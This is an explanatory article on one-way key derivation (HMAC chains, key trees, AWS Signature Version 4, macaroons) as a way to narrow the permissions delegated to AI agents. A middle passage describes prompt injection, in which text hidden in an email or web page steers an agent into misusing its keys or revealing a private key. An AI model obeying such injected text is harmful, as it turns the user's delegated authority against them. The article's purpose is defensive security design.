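# One-way key derivation as a limit on what AI agents are permitted to do

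## Agents, credentials and the meaning of escalation

One-way key derivation computes a new secret key from an existing one in a way that makes it impractical to recover the old key from the new one. Engineers have long used it to make many keys from one, and it can also limit an AI agent's permissions. A user or an online service keeps a powerful key, derives a narrower one for a single purpose, such as reading one month of a calendar, and gives the agent only the narrower key. If the method works as hoped, the agent cannot turn its narrow permission into a broader one, however capable it is and whatever anyone persuades it to try.

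### Why agents hold credentials

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code and sending requests to online services. To act on a person's account, it needs a credential, which is data that a service accepts as grounds for allowing a request. A typical credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and that the customer's software attaches to each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands a service offers to other programs.) *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a permission, which is one specific operation that a policy allows, from authority, which is the whole range of resources that someone can reach and effects that they can produce.

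The easy way to equip an agent is to give it a complete key or password, with all the authority that carries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the security guidance that American organizations follow. Its August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, describes people giving agents their own personal and work credentials as a "common pattern". Long-lived API keys are also popular because they are often the fastest way to get a prototype running. The post describes API keys as broad and unscoped, although some services let customers restrict them. An unrestricted key lets an agent that only needs to read one record delete all of them. Such keys are also often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

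Sharing a key also hides who used it. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, compares it to telling a friend your personal entry code for a night club. The club cannot tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut your friend out without changing your own code. The report, a draft from an industry body, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this impersonation. True delegation lets you revoke your friend's access separately, and the record shows who used it.

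Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents pursue ambitious goals by splitting them into parts, and that an orchestrating agent may assign a part to a sub-agent or a specialist model. Assigning the work means assigning some authority to do it. An agent preparing a report might have one sub-agent collect the figures and another check the draft, and neither needs the key for sending the finished report to a client. Passing on a credential that permits no more than the one it came from is called attenuation.

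Forbidding agents to delegate their permissions is a poor alternative. As Bucci and colleagues point out, a party that may not delegate can still share its secret, which usually grants more than the one permission needed, or relay requests for someone else. Either way, the audit trail no longer shows who did what. Agents have less reason to do either when the system makes narrow delegation easy.

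### The case for authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the agent is using. Their example is an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste credit card details into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget then depends on the model's reliability and resistance to manipulation. Alternatively, the user could authorize the agent to buy from particular booking services that store the card and enforce a spending limit themselves, so the limit holds even if the model ignores it.

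They add a reason that applies even when there is no attacker. The service cannot see a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. In another of their examples, a medical portal treats an agent logging in for a physician as able to do whatever a physician can. The agent cannot process video, so it reaches a diagnosis without a specialist's recorded assessment, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credential had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for human review.

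Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on identifying the agent. Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent's identity is worth much, because a program that exists for seconds cannot be the responsible party and a malicious user can start another. They would have services require proof that a request is authorized, and trace responsibility back through the chain of delegations. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) also asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so implies for the people behind them. Derived keys fit more naturally with the authorization approach, because a valid key is evidence that somebody with the parent key granted a permission, and it contains no name unless the designer includes one.

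The official American view leans toward identity but also includes attenuation. In February 2026, NIST used *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to ask the public, among other things, how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In that August post, which draws on the responses, Galluzzo argues that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. The credentials should be narrow in scope, valid only for a particular service, and as short-lived as the agents that carry them. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which turns from current practice to design.

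NIST starts from existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens, and South and colleagues also build on OAuth. In such systems a server issues the tokens, and a holder who wants a narrower token typically has to request it from a server. One-way derivation lets the holder compute the narrower credential alone, in microseconds. This is much of its appeal for an agent that starts dozens of short-lived sub-agents.

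### Computing one key from another

A secret key is a string of random bits, commonly 256 of them, so there are far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. A one-way function f is quick to compute, but given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, no feasible amount of computing will find x or any other input with the same output.

One-wayness alone is not enough to control permissions. Suppose a service applied a one-way function to its parent key and gave every agent the same result. Nobody could recover the parent key, but an agent that was only supposed to read a calendar could use its key to delete the calendar too.

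The service needs a pseudorandom function (PRF), a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks that key, even after they have seen its outputs on other inputs. Cryptographers define this through a game in which a player submits inputs and receives answers, either from the function or from a source that picks a random answer for each new input. The function qualifies as a PRF if no feasible strategy lets the player tell the two apart noticeably more often than by guessing. Seeing a thousand outputs is therefore no practical help in predicting the output for a new input.

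HMAC is the standard practical example. It builds a keyed function out of an ordinary hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. For a key K and a message m,

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) ),

where ipad and opad are two fixed, public patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. In words: mix the key with one pattern and hash the result together with the message, then mix the key with the other pattern and hash that together with the first hash. Services use HMAC to check that a message came from someone with the key, and also as a PRF for making new keys.

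Suppose a calendar service holds a random parent key K. To let an agent read the appointments for December 2026, it computes

D = HMAC(K, "calendar/read/2026-12")

and gives D to the agent. The text in quotation marks is the label, and it can be public. The service need not store D, because it can compute D again from K and the label whenever the agent makes a request. The agent cannot get from D to K. Nor does D help it find HMAC(K, "calendar/write/2026-12"), although the two labels differ by a single word.

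However, D limits the agent only because a verifier, the part of the service that checks credentials, connects D with its label and refuses anything except reading December's appointments. The arithmetic does not make D read-only, so a verifier that misreads the label or skips the check removes the restriction, even if nobody has broken HMAC.

### Deputies, strangers and bearers

Long before language models, programmers knew that a program could misuse its authority without anyone stealing it. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. In the version that Bucci and colleagues tell, a compiler (a program that translates source code) runs with Bob's permissions. Alice asks it to translate a file and write the output to log.txt, which Bob may change and Alice may only read. The compiler complies, wiping out the billing records in the log. Alice never acquired Bob's permission.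 She only named a file, and the compiler used Bob's permission to write to it. Bucci and colleagues trace the flaw to letting one party choose the resource while another party's permission makes the action possible. A key that works for a single resource reduces this separation, because choosing the key also chooses the resource. However, an agent that holds several such keys can still pick the wrong one at someone else's suggestion.

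Prompt injection is the usual way to make such a suggestion to an AI agent. An attacker places text where the agent will read it, in an email or on a web page, and words it so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In conventional software, the programmer fixes the possible sequences of operations in advance and keeps them apart from untrusted data. An agent, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, works out its next steps during the task from a context that mixes instructions with retrieved material, so injected text can change what it does. They argue that a document may inform an agent's decision but should not gain authority merely by entering its context. A language model has no dependable internal barrier to prevent this, so the limit has to be enforced outside the model.

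Many credentials are also bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. An agent that sends D itself with every request is using D as a bearer credential, so anyone who copies D from a log can read the calendar too. The alternative is proof of possession, which also requires the user of a credential to prove control of a separate private key. NIST recommends it against token theft. It helps less if the agent holds the private key and an attacker can talk the agent into revealing it. Bucci and colleagues think it is an open question whether anyone will ever build an agent immune to a sufficiently clever prompt.

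### Five outcomes that people call escalation

Escalation, in the sense that matters here, means that an agent, or someone steering it, obtains effects that the delegated permission was not meant to allow. Writers on security use the word for at least five different outcomes:

1. Recovering the parent key, and with it every key that the parent can produce.
2. Obtaining a sibling key, which comes from the same parent under another label, or some wider key.
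3. Removing a restriction from a credential, such as an expiry date, so that the service accepts it for more than before.
4. Getting a party with wider authority to act, as Alice did with the compiler.
5. Using a permission within its limits for a purpose that the delegator did not intend.

Using a permission for an unintended purpose is misuse rather than escalation in the strict sense. Bucci and colleagues imagine an agent that pays a user's bills the day before they fall due. It needs permission to move money, and could use that permission to put the money into a risky venture. This would be misuse because the credential permits the transfer. The user may still be ruined, so misuse is serious, but the remedy is a narrower permission or a check on the particular payment, since a stronger derivation function would not prevent the transfer.

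One-way derivation directly addresses only attempts to recover the parent key, obtain another key or remove a restriction. One-wayness in the textbook sense protects the parent key, and pseudorandomness protects its sibling keys. A restriction is safe if the designer feeds it into the derivation, because removing it would then require running the function backwards. Even in these cases, the protection is only against computing a key. An agent that finds the root key, the topmost parent key, in a configuration file does not need to derive it. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still exploit a vulnerability or find an orphaned credential, one that somebody left behind.

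Getting another party to act requires no forbidden computation, and with AI agents the line between this and misuse depends on whose point of view one takes. Suppose a stranger's email induces an agent to read out December's appointments. The stranger has gained access to a calendar they could not read before, by using the agent as a deputy. For the user who issued the key, though, the agent performed the operation that the label names. No key was passed to anyone else, and every check by the service succeeded.

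An ordinary program with a narrow key can have bugs, but its owner can inspect the code to see what it will do with the key. An agent's instructions can come partly from text written by strangers, and its owner often cannot say in advance which permissions the task will require, so there is pressure to issue broad ones. The question is therefore how much escalation one-way derivation prevents when the agent holding the derived key may, at any moment, be following a stranger's instructions.

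## How a tree of derived keys encodes access to data

The calendar service had to check every request, because its derived key was only a string that the service was set up to accept. Derived keys were originally used for the simpler job of controlling who can decrypt data. An owner encrypts the data, and anyone with the right key can decrypt it. No service decides who may read what, so the owner can store the encrypted files on a rented server without trusting it. Crampton, Farley and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information*, recommend this approach for data that many people read, that the owner seldom changes, and that travels over unprotected networks.

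If each folder has its own random key, someone entitled to a thousand folders has to store a thousand keys and receive another for each new folder. With key derivation, they store one key and compute the others from it when needed.

Selim Akl and Peter Taylor published a way to do this in 1983, and Crampton (2010), in *Practical and Efficient Cryptographic Enforcement of Interval-Based Access Control Policies*, credits them with the first such scheme. A central authority picks a secret number K₀ and publishes M, the product of two large secret primes. Each position i in an organization gets a public whole number tᵢ and a secret key

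Kᵢ = K₀^tᵢ mod M.

The authority chooses the numbers so that tⱼ divides tᵢ exactly when position i is at or below position j. A manager at j can then compute a subordinate's key by raising Kⱼ to the power tᵢ/tⱼ. Computing a manager's key from a subordinate's requires extracting a root modulo M, which cryptographers consider infeasible without the two primes.

Carelessly chosen exponents make the scheme insecure. If one employee holds K₀² and another holds K₀³, they can divide the second by the first to get K₀, which yields every key in the organization. MacKinnon, Taylor and colleagues (1985) explain the original repair in *An Optimal Algorithm for Assigning Cryptographic Keys to Control Access*. It builds each exponent tᵢ from distinct primes so that colluding outsiders can never combine their exponents into the one they want. This works, but they estimate that the numbers reach about 500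 digits with 200 positions.

A worse problem is that, in a company with divisions, departments and projects, starting one new project would force the authority to recompute the keys of all the other projects. Sandhu pointed this out in 1987 in *On Some Cryptographic Solutions for Access Control in a Tree Hierarchy*, and preferred to compute a child's key by encrypting the child's name under the parent's key. This method handles only trees, but it needs no table of public numbers, and a new project needs only a name. Sandhu expected real hierarchies to have at most a dozen levels or so, which means that deriving a key at the bottom from the key at the top would take about ten encryptions. The modern method is the same, except that a designer today might use HMAC instead of a cipher.

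### Linking one key to another

Chan (2007), in *On the Compression of Cryptographic Keys*, asked how far derivation can reduce key storage when permissions follow no particular pattern. Chan's motive was that wireless sensors and radio tags have little secure memory.

Suppose a resource with label r has the key k, and another with label r′ has the key k′. Ordinarily the designer would pick both keys at random. Chan instead computes the second from the first,

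k′ = f_k(r ‖ r′),

where f is a PRF that takes k as its secret key and the two labels, joined end to end, as its input. Chan calls this key linking. Anyone who has k can compute k′ and need not store it. Anyone entitled only to r′ stores k′ itself, which to them looks like any other random key.

A designer may derive k′ from k only if everyone entitled to k is also entitled to k′, because every holder of k can compute k′. If P is the group entitled to k and P′ the group entitled to k′, P must be a subset of P′. The parent key therefore belongs to the smaller group, even though it opens more. For example, a company might give a few people a key that opens all its documents, and give all staff a key derived from it that opens only the staff handbook.

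The PRF cannot check this condition. HMAC will compute a payroll key from the handbook key without reporting an error, and every employee can then read the payroll. To find the permissible links, Chan sorts the resources by the size of their groups, then links each one to the resource with the largest group that is smaller than its own and wholly inside it. The resulting links are reliable only if the list of who is entitled to each resource is accurate.

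### An archive with three key holders

Take a user who keeps an encrypted archive and wants help with the accounts. The user holds the root key R. An orchestrating agent is to handle the invoices, so the user's software computes

A = f_R("/" ‖ "/invoices")

and gives A to the orchestrator. The orchestrator starts a sub-agent to total this year's invoices, computes

B = f_A("/invoices" ‖ "/invoices/2026")

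and passes on B. Chan's condition holds at both steps. Only the user is entitled to the whole archive, the user and the orchestrator are entitled to the invoices, and all three are entitled to the invoices for 2026. (The archive software encrypts the files in a folder under a second key, computed from the folder's key, so that a key for reading files does not double as a key for deriving others.)

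| Folder | User, holding R | Orchestrator, holding A | Sub-agent, holding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| /medical | yes | no | no |
| /invoices | yes | yes | no |
| /invoices/2025 | yes | yes | no |
| /invoices/2026 | yes | yes | yes |
| /invoices/2026/march | yes | yes | yes |
| /invoices/2027, not yet created | yes | yes | no |

To reach last year's invoices, the sub-agent would have to recover A from B or predict what f produces from A on a label it has never seen. If a second sub-agent holds the key for 2025, the two can read 2025 and 2026 between them, but pooling their keys gives them no help in deriving the key for 2024. Akl and Taylor's scheme lacks this protection if its exponents are chosen carelessly, because holders can then combine their keys to derive others they were not given.

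The orchestrator derived B without the user's input, and it could just as easily have given A to the sub-agent. Key derivation allows a key holder to pass on less access than it has, but does not require it to.

As the last row shows, the orchestrator can already compute the key for /invoices/2027, and for any other name that someone might later create under /invoices. Permission for a folder in a key tree therefore covers anything added to the folder later. If a user puts a confidential settlement in /invoices/disputes, the orchestrator can read it, even though the user did nothing that looked like sharing.

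Ordinary symmetric encryption also uses the same key for reading and writing, so the sub-agent could encrypt a forged invoice that the user's software would open like a real one. To store the forgery on the server, it would still need permission that B does not grant.

### Time ranges in a binary tree

Time is a sequence of moments without the natural hierarchy that folders have, so an owner who wants to share data from one period needs a tree whose branches cover ranges of time.

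Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, invented a tree of derived keys to show that anyone with a one-way function can build a pseudorandom function (PRF). Their construction starts with a secret string at the root of a binary tree. A generator stretches that string into two strings, each as long as the original, which become the left and right children. The same step is repeated on each child down to the leaves. The PRF's input is a list of bits that gives a path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and its output is the string at the leaf where the path ends.

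*TimeCrypt* (Burkhalter, Hithnawi and colleagues, 2018) uses a tree of derived keys to control access to continuous measurements, such as the output of a heart-rate monitor, that a person stores encrypted in the cloud and shares in part with a doctor or a trainer. The major databases for such data that the researchers examined could, at best, grant or refuse access to an entire stream. TimeCrypt divides the stream into short time slots and assigns each leaf of the tree to one slot. A hash function H serves as the generator, so a parent string x has the left child H(0 ‖ x) and the right child H(1 ‖ x).

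Take eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, with a tree three levels deep. Slot 5 is 101 in binary, so its key is

H(1 ‖ H(0 ‖ H(1 ‖ root))).

To share slots 2 to 6, the owner hands over three keys:

- the key for node 01, which gives slots 2 (010) and 3 (011);
- the key for node 10, which gives slots 4 (100) and 5 (101);
- the key for node 110, which is slot 6 itself.

The owner cannot use fewer keys by handing over node 1, because that would also open slot 7. With eight slots, the worst case is the range from slot 1 to slot 6, which needs four keys. In a tree with n leaves, a range never needs more than 2(log₂ n − 1) keys, so doubling the length of the record adds at most two keys.

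Burkhalter and colleagues tested a case in which an owner shares a year of data from 1,000 streams. Sending the tree nodes takes 1.28 megabytes, compared with 50 gigabytes for sending every slot's key separately. The owner's software computes the nodes for all 1,000 streams in 145 milliseconds, and the recipient can then derive 400,000 slot keys per second. With a tree of about a billion leaves, encrypting one value takes 5.1 microseconds on a laptop, most of it spent walking down the tree. A server under heavy load handled 2.9% less traffic than it did with unencrypted data.

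TimeCrypt's encryption can also reveal data that the owner did not mean to share, even when the key tree works correctly. To make totals fast, TimeCrypt encrypts the summary of slot i by adding kᵢ − kᵢ₊₁ to it. When the server adds up neighbouring slots, the inner keys cancel, and the reader needs only the two keys at the ends to decrypt the total. If the owner shares the morning and the evening but not the afternoon, the recipient has the key at each end of the gap and can decrypt the afternoon's total. The recipient does this using only keys that the owner chose to release, without inverting a hash.

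Burkhalter and colleagues propose a fix that interrupts the cancelling at fixed boundaries. Daily boundaries make decrypting a monthly total 14.5 times slower, though it still takes less than a millisecond. The default setting leaves the gap open, so an owner who shares separate intervals has to know about it.

The cancelling is also useful for limiting detail. If an owner releases only every sixtieth key, a doctor can read hourly totals from one-minute slots, but nothing finer. The owner must still make sure the shared totals do not overlap, since anyone could subtract one from another and recover finer detail.

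### What fits in a tree and what does not

Boneh and Waters (2013), in *Constrained Pseudorandom Functions and Their Applications*, use the term "constrained key" for a key that lets its holder compute a PRF on a chosen set of inputs and on no others. In the binary tree, each key corresponds to one prefix, the bits of its node, and covers exactly the inputs that begin with that prefix.

A subfolder is represented by one prefix, and a time range by a few. A fixed list is represented by a set of prefixes, with one key for each entry. The entries may be operations, such as /invoices/2026/list and /invoices/2026/append, but keys can restrict operations only if a service checks the key before it acts.

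Suppose an agent needs the March invoices of every year, and the archive files them by year and then by month. No single node in the tree matches this pattern, because it leaves the earlier part of the label (the year) open and fixes the later part (the month). The user can hand out a separate March key for each year, or refile the archive by month and then by year. Boneh and Waters also built single keys for patterns of this kind, and even for any condition that a circuit can compute, but they had to use multilinear maps, which are much heavier and less settled mathematically than hashing. Boneh, Lewi and Wu acknowledge in *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately* that attacks later invalidated many of the basic assumptions about those maps. They also mention constructions from standard lattice assumptions, but those are for a single constrained key, and a user with several agents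 needs several.

Exceptions are awkward too. Once the orchestrator has the key for /invoices, the user cannot exclude /invoices/2024, because the orchestrator can compute that key itself. The user has to plan the exception beforehand and withhold the key for /invoices. For the binary tree, Boneh and colleagues describe a method that follows the path from the root to the forbidden leaf and releases the key for the sibling of each node along the way. To give away all eight slots except slot 5, the owner releases the keys for nodes 0, 11 and 100. This takes few keys because the tree has a fixed set of leaves, but a folder can gain new subfolders. A user who wants to share all the invoices except those for 2024 therefore has to issue a key for each other year, then issue another every January.

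No key tree can encode a limit on total use, such as "at most ten requests" or "no more than $500 this month". Using a key does not change it, so it works the same on the thousandth use as on the first. Enforcing such a limit requires somebody to keep count. Boneh and colleagues describe a company that gives an employee, Alice, a constrained key for approving her own spending requests up to $500. That caps each request, but Alice could still submit a hundred of them. A tree could handle a cap on single payments as a range of amounts, the way it handles time slots, if a service demanded a different key for each amount.

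The date in a key's label tells you when the data was recorded, not when the key can be used. A key for December 2026 opens the data recorded that month, and it will still open that data in 2030. Access expires only if a service refuses late requests or the owner encrypts the data again under a new key.

A key can grant access based on what a file contains only if the files were sorted by content before they were encrypted. For example, "invoices that do not mention a patient's name" works as a permission if the archive software inspects each invoice before encrypting it and files it under a suitable label. If the agent has to do the checking instead, it must first decrypt and read the invoices that the permission is meant to exclude.

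### When permissions overlap

A tree also forces its designer to choose one order in which to divide the data, and whichever order is chosen, some agents will need access to more than one branch. Suppose a sub-agent preparing a tax return needs /invoices/2026 and /travel/2026. The only key that covers both is R, so the user should issue two keys instead. If the archive were arranged by year first, one key for /2026 might be enough, but an agent that needed every invoice would then need a key for each year.

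Chan proved that no arrangement of links avoids this entirely. Let n be the number of users and m the number of resources, counting resources with exactly the same group of users only once. Then some user must store at least m/n keys, rounded up. If k′ is derived from k, everyone entitled to k is also entitled to k′, and since the two groups differ, at least one person is entitled to k′ but not to k. That person cannot derive k′ and has to store it. Someone must also store any key that is not derived from another. Each of the m keys is therefore stored by at least one user, so the n users store at least m keys in total, and one of them must store at least the average.

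In the archive example, the root, the invoices and the 2026 invoices are three resources with different groups, and there are three holders. The bound is therefore one key per holder, which is what each one stores. In Chan's example, four users form every possible group of two or more, which makes 11 groups, each with its own key. Without linking, each user stores 7 keys. The bound is 11/4, rounded up to 3, and in Chan's best arrangement no user stores more than 4.

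The growth in stored keys is more discouraging when every pair of agents needs a private channel. Without linking, each of 101 agents would store 100 keys. Linking reduces this to 51, and the lower bound is 50, so the load can be halved at best. Chan regards this as a negative result. Designers of sensor networks had gone lower by using the same key for several pairs, but a thief who opened one device could then listen in on others.

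The bound is also only a minimum, and the actual number of keys can be well above it when permissions are irregular. In Chan's example with eight users and five resources, the bound is one key, but the user with the most keys holds three before linking and still holds three however the five resources are linked. Linking works best when all users have access to about the same number of resources and no resource is shared with far more users than the rest. That pattern is unlikely when an assistant has a dozen unrelated errands and its sub-agents each need a different mix of folders.

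A designer can get around the bound by encrypting one key under another and publishing the result where everybody can fetch it. Chan counts only keys that users store or derive from one another, whereas published items let a single key have several parents. Crampton and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small policy with eight overlapping classes and one user in each. Without anything published, their best tree needs 11 keys in total. With 10 published items, each of the eight users needs only one key. For time ranges, Crampton's results imply that in a record of eight slots, the person with slots 2 to 6 could hold one key instead of three if the owner published 56 encrypted keys to serve every possible range. Somebody has to store the published items, keep them available and update them.

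Memory is hardly a constraint for AI agents, since fifty-one keys take up less than two kilobytes. Chan was writing about devices for which that mattered. The burden falls on whoever has to work out which keys a task requires, deliver them all and track who received what. When that gets tedious, they can always hand over the key of the nearest common ancestor instead. The tax agent that needed two folders then gets R, which also gives it access to the medical records.

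## Derived keys that authorize requests

A service can check each request before acting on it, so it can enforce limits that an encryption key cannot, such as an expiry date or a monthly budget. The calendar service relies on such checks, and its key D has one label for the whole permission.

Several real systems instead build the permission one restriction at a time, and some let any holder add the next restriction without contacting the service.

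### Giving up rights in Amoeba

The designers of Amoeba, an operating system from Amsterdam that ran across many networked computers, described such a method in 1986. To use a file, an Amoeba program presented a capability, a short record that named the server, the file and the permitted operations. The record ended with a random-looking number that made it hard to forge. In one version of the design, a program had to send its capability back to the server and request a weaker one before it could pass on read-only access. The designers looked for a way to avoid this extra request.

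In this scheme, each right has its own public one-way function. When the server creates a file, it picks a random number R, stores it, and gives it to the file's owner in a capability with every right switched on. Suppose the owner wants an assistant to read and write the file but not delete it. The owner replaces R with F_delete(R), switches off the delete right in the capability, and passes the capability to the assistant. The assistant can then give a printing program a capability containing F_write(F_delete(R)), with the write right switched off too.

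When the printing program presents its capability, the server looks up R, applies the function for each missing right and compares the result with the number it received. If the program has re-enabled the write right, the server computes only F_delete(R), and the numbers differ. To make them match, the program would have to invert F_write.

The record does not include the order in which holders removed rights, so the functions must give the same result regardless of the order in which they are applied, and few one-way functions do. Raising a number to a power modulo M, as Akl and Taylor did, is one candidate, but it could bring back the problem they faced with colluding holders.

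### A signing key for one day, region and service

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, rents out computing and storage, and its customers' software uses one-way derivation whenever it signs a request by the standard method, Signature Version 4. Each customer has a secret access key, which AWS also knows. The software never signs a request with this key directly. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* works through an example for S3, the storage service, in the region us-east-1 on 24 May 2013:

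DateKey = HMAC("AWS4" ‖ secret, "20130524")

RegionKey = HMAC(DateKey, "us-east-1")

ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, "s3")

SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")

The software then puts the details of the request into a standard form and hashes them. It joins the hash to the time and the list of labels, then computes the HMAC of the combined text under SigningKey to produce the signature. It sends the signature with the request, but not the key. As AWS explains, the receiving service recreates the signature from the same information and rejects the request if the two signatures differ.

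Each key in the chain can produce those below it and none above. A customer could therefore stop at any step and hand over the key at that point:

| Key | Requests that its holder could sign |
|---|---|
| Secret access key | Any date, any region, any service |
| DateKey | Dated 24 May 2013, any region, any service |
| RegionKey | Dated 24 May 2013, in us-east-1, any service |
| ServiceKey | Dated 24 May 2013, in us-east-1, to S3 |
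| SigningKey | The same requests as ServiceKey |

The last step sets the key's purpose, using the constant "aws4_request" for everyone. If AWS wanted a key for another purpose with the same date, region and service, it could end the chain with a different constant, and nobody could compute the new key from SigningKey.

The date is a looser limit than it appears, because S3 accepts a signing key for seven days. Customers can use the key to create a presigned web link that lasts that long and, for example, lets anyone who has it download a file. Someone who obtains the 24 May key on 29 May can still create a link dated 24 May and use it for another day or two.

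None of the labels names an operation, so SigningKey works as well for deleting a file as for reading it. What its holder may do inside S3 depends on policies that AWS stores separately, which may be attached to the user, the session, the file store or the customer's organization. According to AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs*, S3 applies these policies when it processes the request, so a link that worked earlier fails if the customer has since withdrawn the signer's permission.

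Keeping policy separate lets a customer change permissions without replacing any keys, but it also means that derivation sets only some of the limits on an agent. If an administrator gives an agent their signing key for S3, the agent can do anything the administrator can do with storage in that region until the key expires. To limit the agent to one folder, the administrator has to set up an account with a suitable policy and derive the key from that account's secret. Or the administrator can keep the key and give the agent a presigned link, which covers one request.

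### Restrictions written into the chain

In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues put the permission itself into the derivation. A macaroon is a bearer credential built from a chain of HMACs, and each restriction in it is called a caveat. The researchers, most of them at Google, drew on Amoeba and on later systems for networked disks. Because a macaroon lists its caveats in order, it can use ordinary HMAC and doesn't need functions that work in any order.

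Their example is a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks. The service has a root key K and picks a random number n, the nonce, for each new macaroon. It computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

The pair n and s₀ is already a macaroon, and it gives full access to every chunk. To restrict it to some of the chunks, the holder computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk in 100..500"),

and to allow only reading,

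s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation == read").

The finished macaroon consists of n, the text of the two caveats and s₂. Birgisson and colleagues call s₂ its signature, although it uses no public key. When the macaroon arrives with a request, the service recomputes the signature from K, n and the caveats in order, and checks that the result matches s₂.

Suppose the service gives an orchestrating agent the macaroon with the signature s₁. The orchestrator can use s₁ as an HMAC key to add the read-only caveat by itself, then pass the result to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can use s₂ to add a third caveat in the same way. If it instead deletes "operation == read" from the text, the service will compute s₁, which won't match the s₂ that the sub-agent presents. The sub-agent would need to supply s₁, the key that produced s₂, and HMAC is designed to keep its key secret from anyone who sees its outputs. Changing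 the range to 100..900 also fails, because it changes every signature from that caveat onward.

All this assumes that the sub-agent does not already have s₁. Adding a caveat creates a new macaroon and leaves the old one valid. If the orchestrator sends its own macaroon along with the narrower one, or leaves it in a file the sub-agent can read, the sub-agent can use the old one. The orchestrator's software therefore has to withhold s₁ from the sub-agent, and also s₀ if the software ever had it.

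Caveats are more flexible than folders in a key tree. A single caveat such as "month == march" covers the March invoices of every year, no matter how the archive is organized, and the holder can make up a new restriction whenever one is needed. But caveats only work if the service can read the data and checks every request.

### Checking what a caveat means

HMAC treats a caveat only as text, as it does the label of the calendar key, so the signature for "operation == read" would match even if the service's software had no code for handling operations. The service must therefore also test each caveat against the request and refuse the request if any caveat is false or unfamiliar. In the procedure that Birgisson and colleagues give, the service lists the conditions that are true of the request, then rejects the macaroon unless every caveat of this ordinary kind is on the list. The service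 never lists a condition it does not recognize, so it also rejects any macaroon with an unfamiliar caveat of this kind.

When two caveats concern the same thing, both must hold. A holder of the macaroon for chunks 100 to 500 can add "chunk in 1..1000" and compute a valid signature, but the macaroon still covers only chunks 100 to 500. If a programmer let the newer caveat replace the older one, any holder could widen its own permission, and the HMAC chain would still verify.

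A caveat also restricts only what its author thought to restrict. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that at first supports only reading, so its macaroons have no caveat about operations. Later the service adds a command for deleting data. Unless the programmers take care, every macaroon already in circulation now permits deletion. They suggest that the service reject the new command when a request uses an old macaroon, or that every macaroon include a caveat from the start listing the versions of the service it is valid for.

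Some conditions are beyond the service's knowledge, such as whether the user has approved a payment. Macaroons handle these with third-party caveats, which require evidence from somebody else. Suppose an orchestrator has a macaroon for making payments and wants a sub-agent to get the user's approval for invoice 31:

1. The orchestrator picks a random key r and adds a caveat made of two encrypted items. One contains r and the condition to be met, and only the approval app on the user's phone can decrypt it. The other contains r, encrypted under the macaroon's current signature.
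2. The sub-agent sends the first item to the app. If the user approves, the app uses r as the root key of a second macaroon, called a discharge, and can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry time five minutes away.
3. The sub-agent sends both macaroons to the payment service. The service recomputes the signature that encrypts the second item, recovers r and uses it to check the discharge.

The payment service needs no information about the app. Before sending the discharge, the sub-agent's software hashes the discharge's signature together with the payment macaroon's signature, so that a dishonest recipient cannot reuse the approval elsewhere. The orchestrator has r and could forge the approval, but would gain nothing, because it already has the macaroon without the caveat.

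Birgisson and colleagues tested third-party caveats for loading shared images. With the discharging done in the user's browser, the average delay was 3 milliseconds per image, much less than the time a person takes to approve a payment.

### The verifier can forge

The main objection to HMAC chains is that checking one requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can make a macaroon with no caveats. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this as an important disadvantage. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), from the hosting company Clever Cloud, gives it as one of the reasons for developing an alternative called Biscuit. If the company's many services all checked the same HMAC-based tokens, each would need a copy of the root key, and an intruder who broke into any one of them could forge tokens with any level of authority.

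The harm a verifier can do by forging macaroons depends on what it protects. A storage service that checks macaroons only for its own chunks can already read and delete those chunks, so forgery gives it little extra power. It could still fabricate a request and blame the user, and nobody could prove from the macaroon which of them had made it. Sharing the key is much riskier when an agent's credential works for email, storage and billing, because an attacker who breaks into the least protected service could then forge requests to the other two.

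A company can reduce the danger without abandoning HMAC. It can give every service its own root key, but then an agent needs a separate macaroon for each service. It can keep one root key on a central server that checks every macaroon, but then no macaroon can be checked when that server is down. Or it can give each verifier a derived key instead of the root key. In Signature Version 4, for example, S3's servers in one region need only that day's SigningKey to check a customer's requests for the day. With that key they could forge requests to themselves, but not to other services or regions. This approach suits macaroons less well because each one begins with its own nonce, so the verifier would need a separate s₀ for each.

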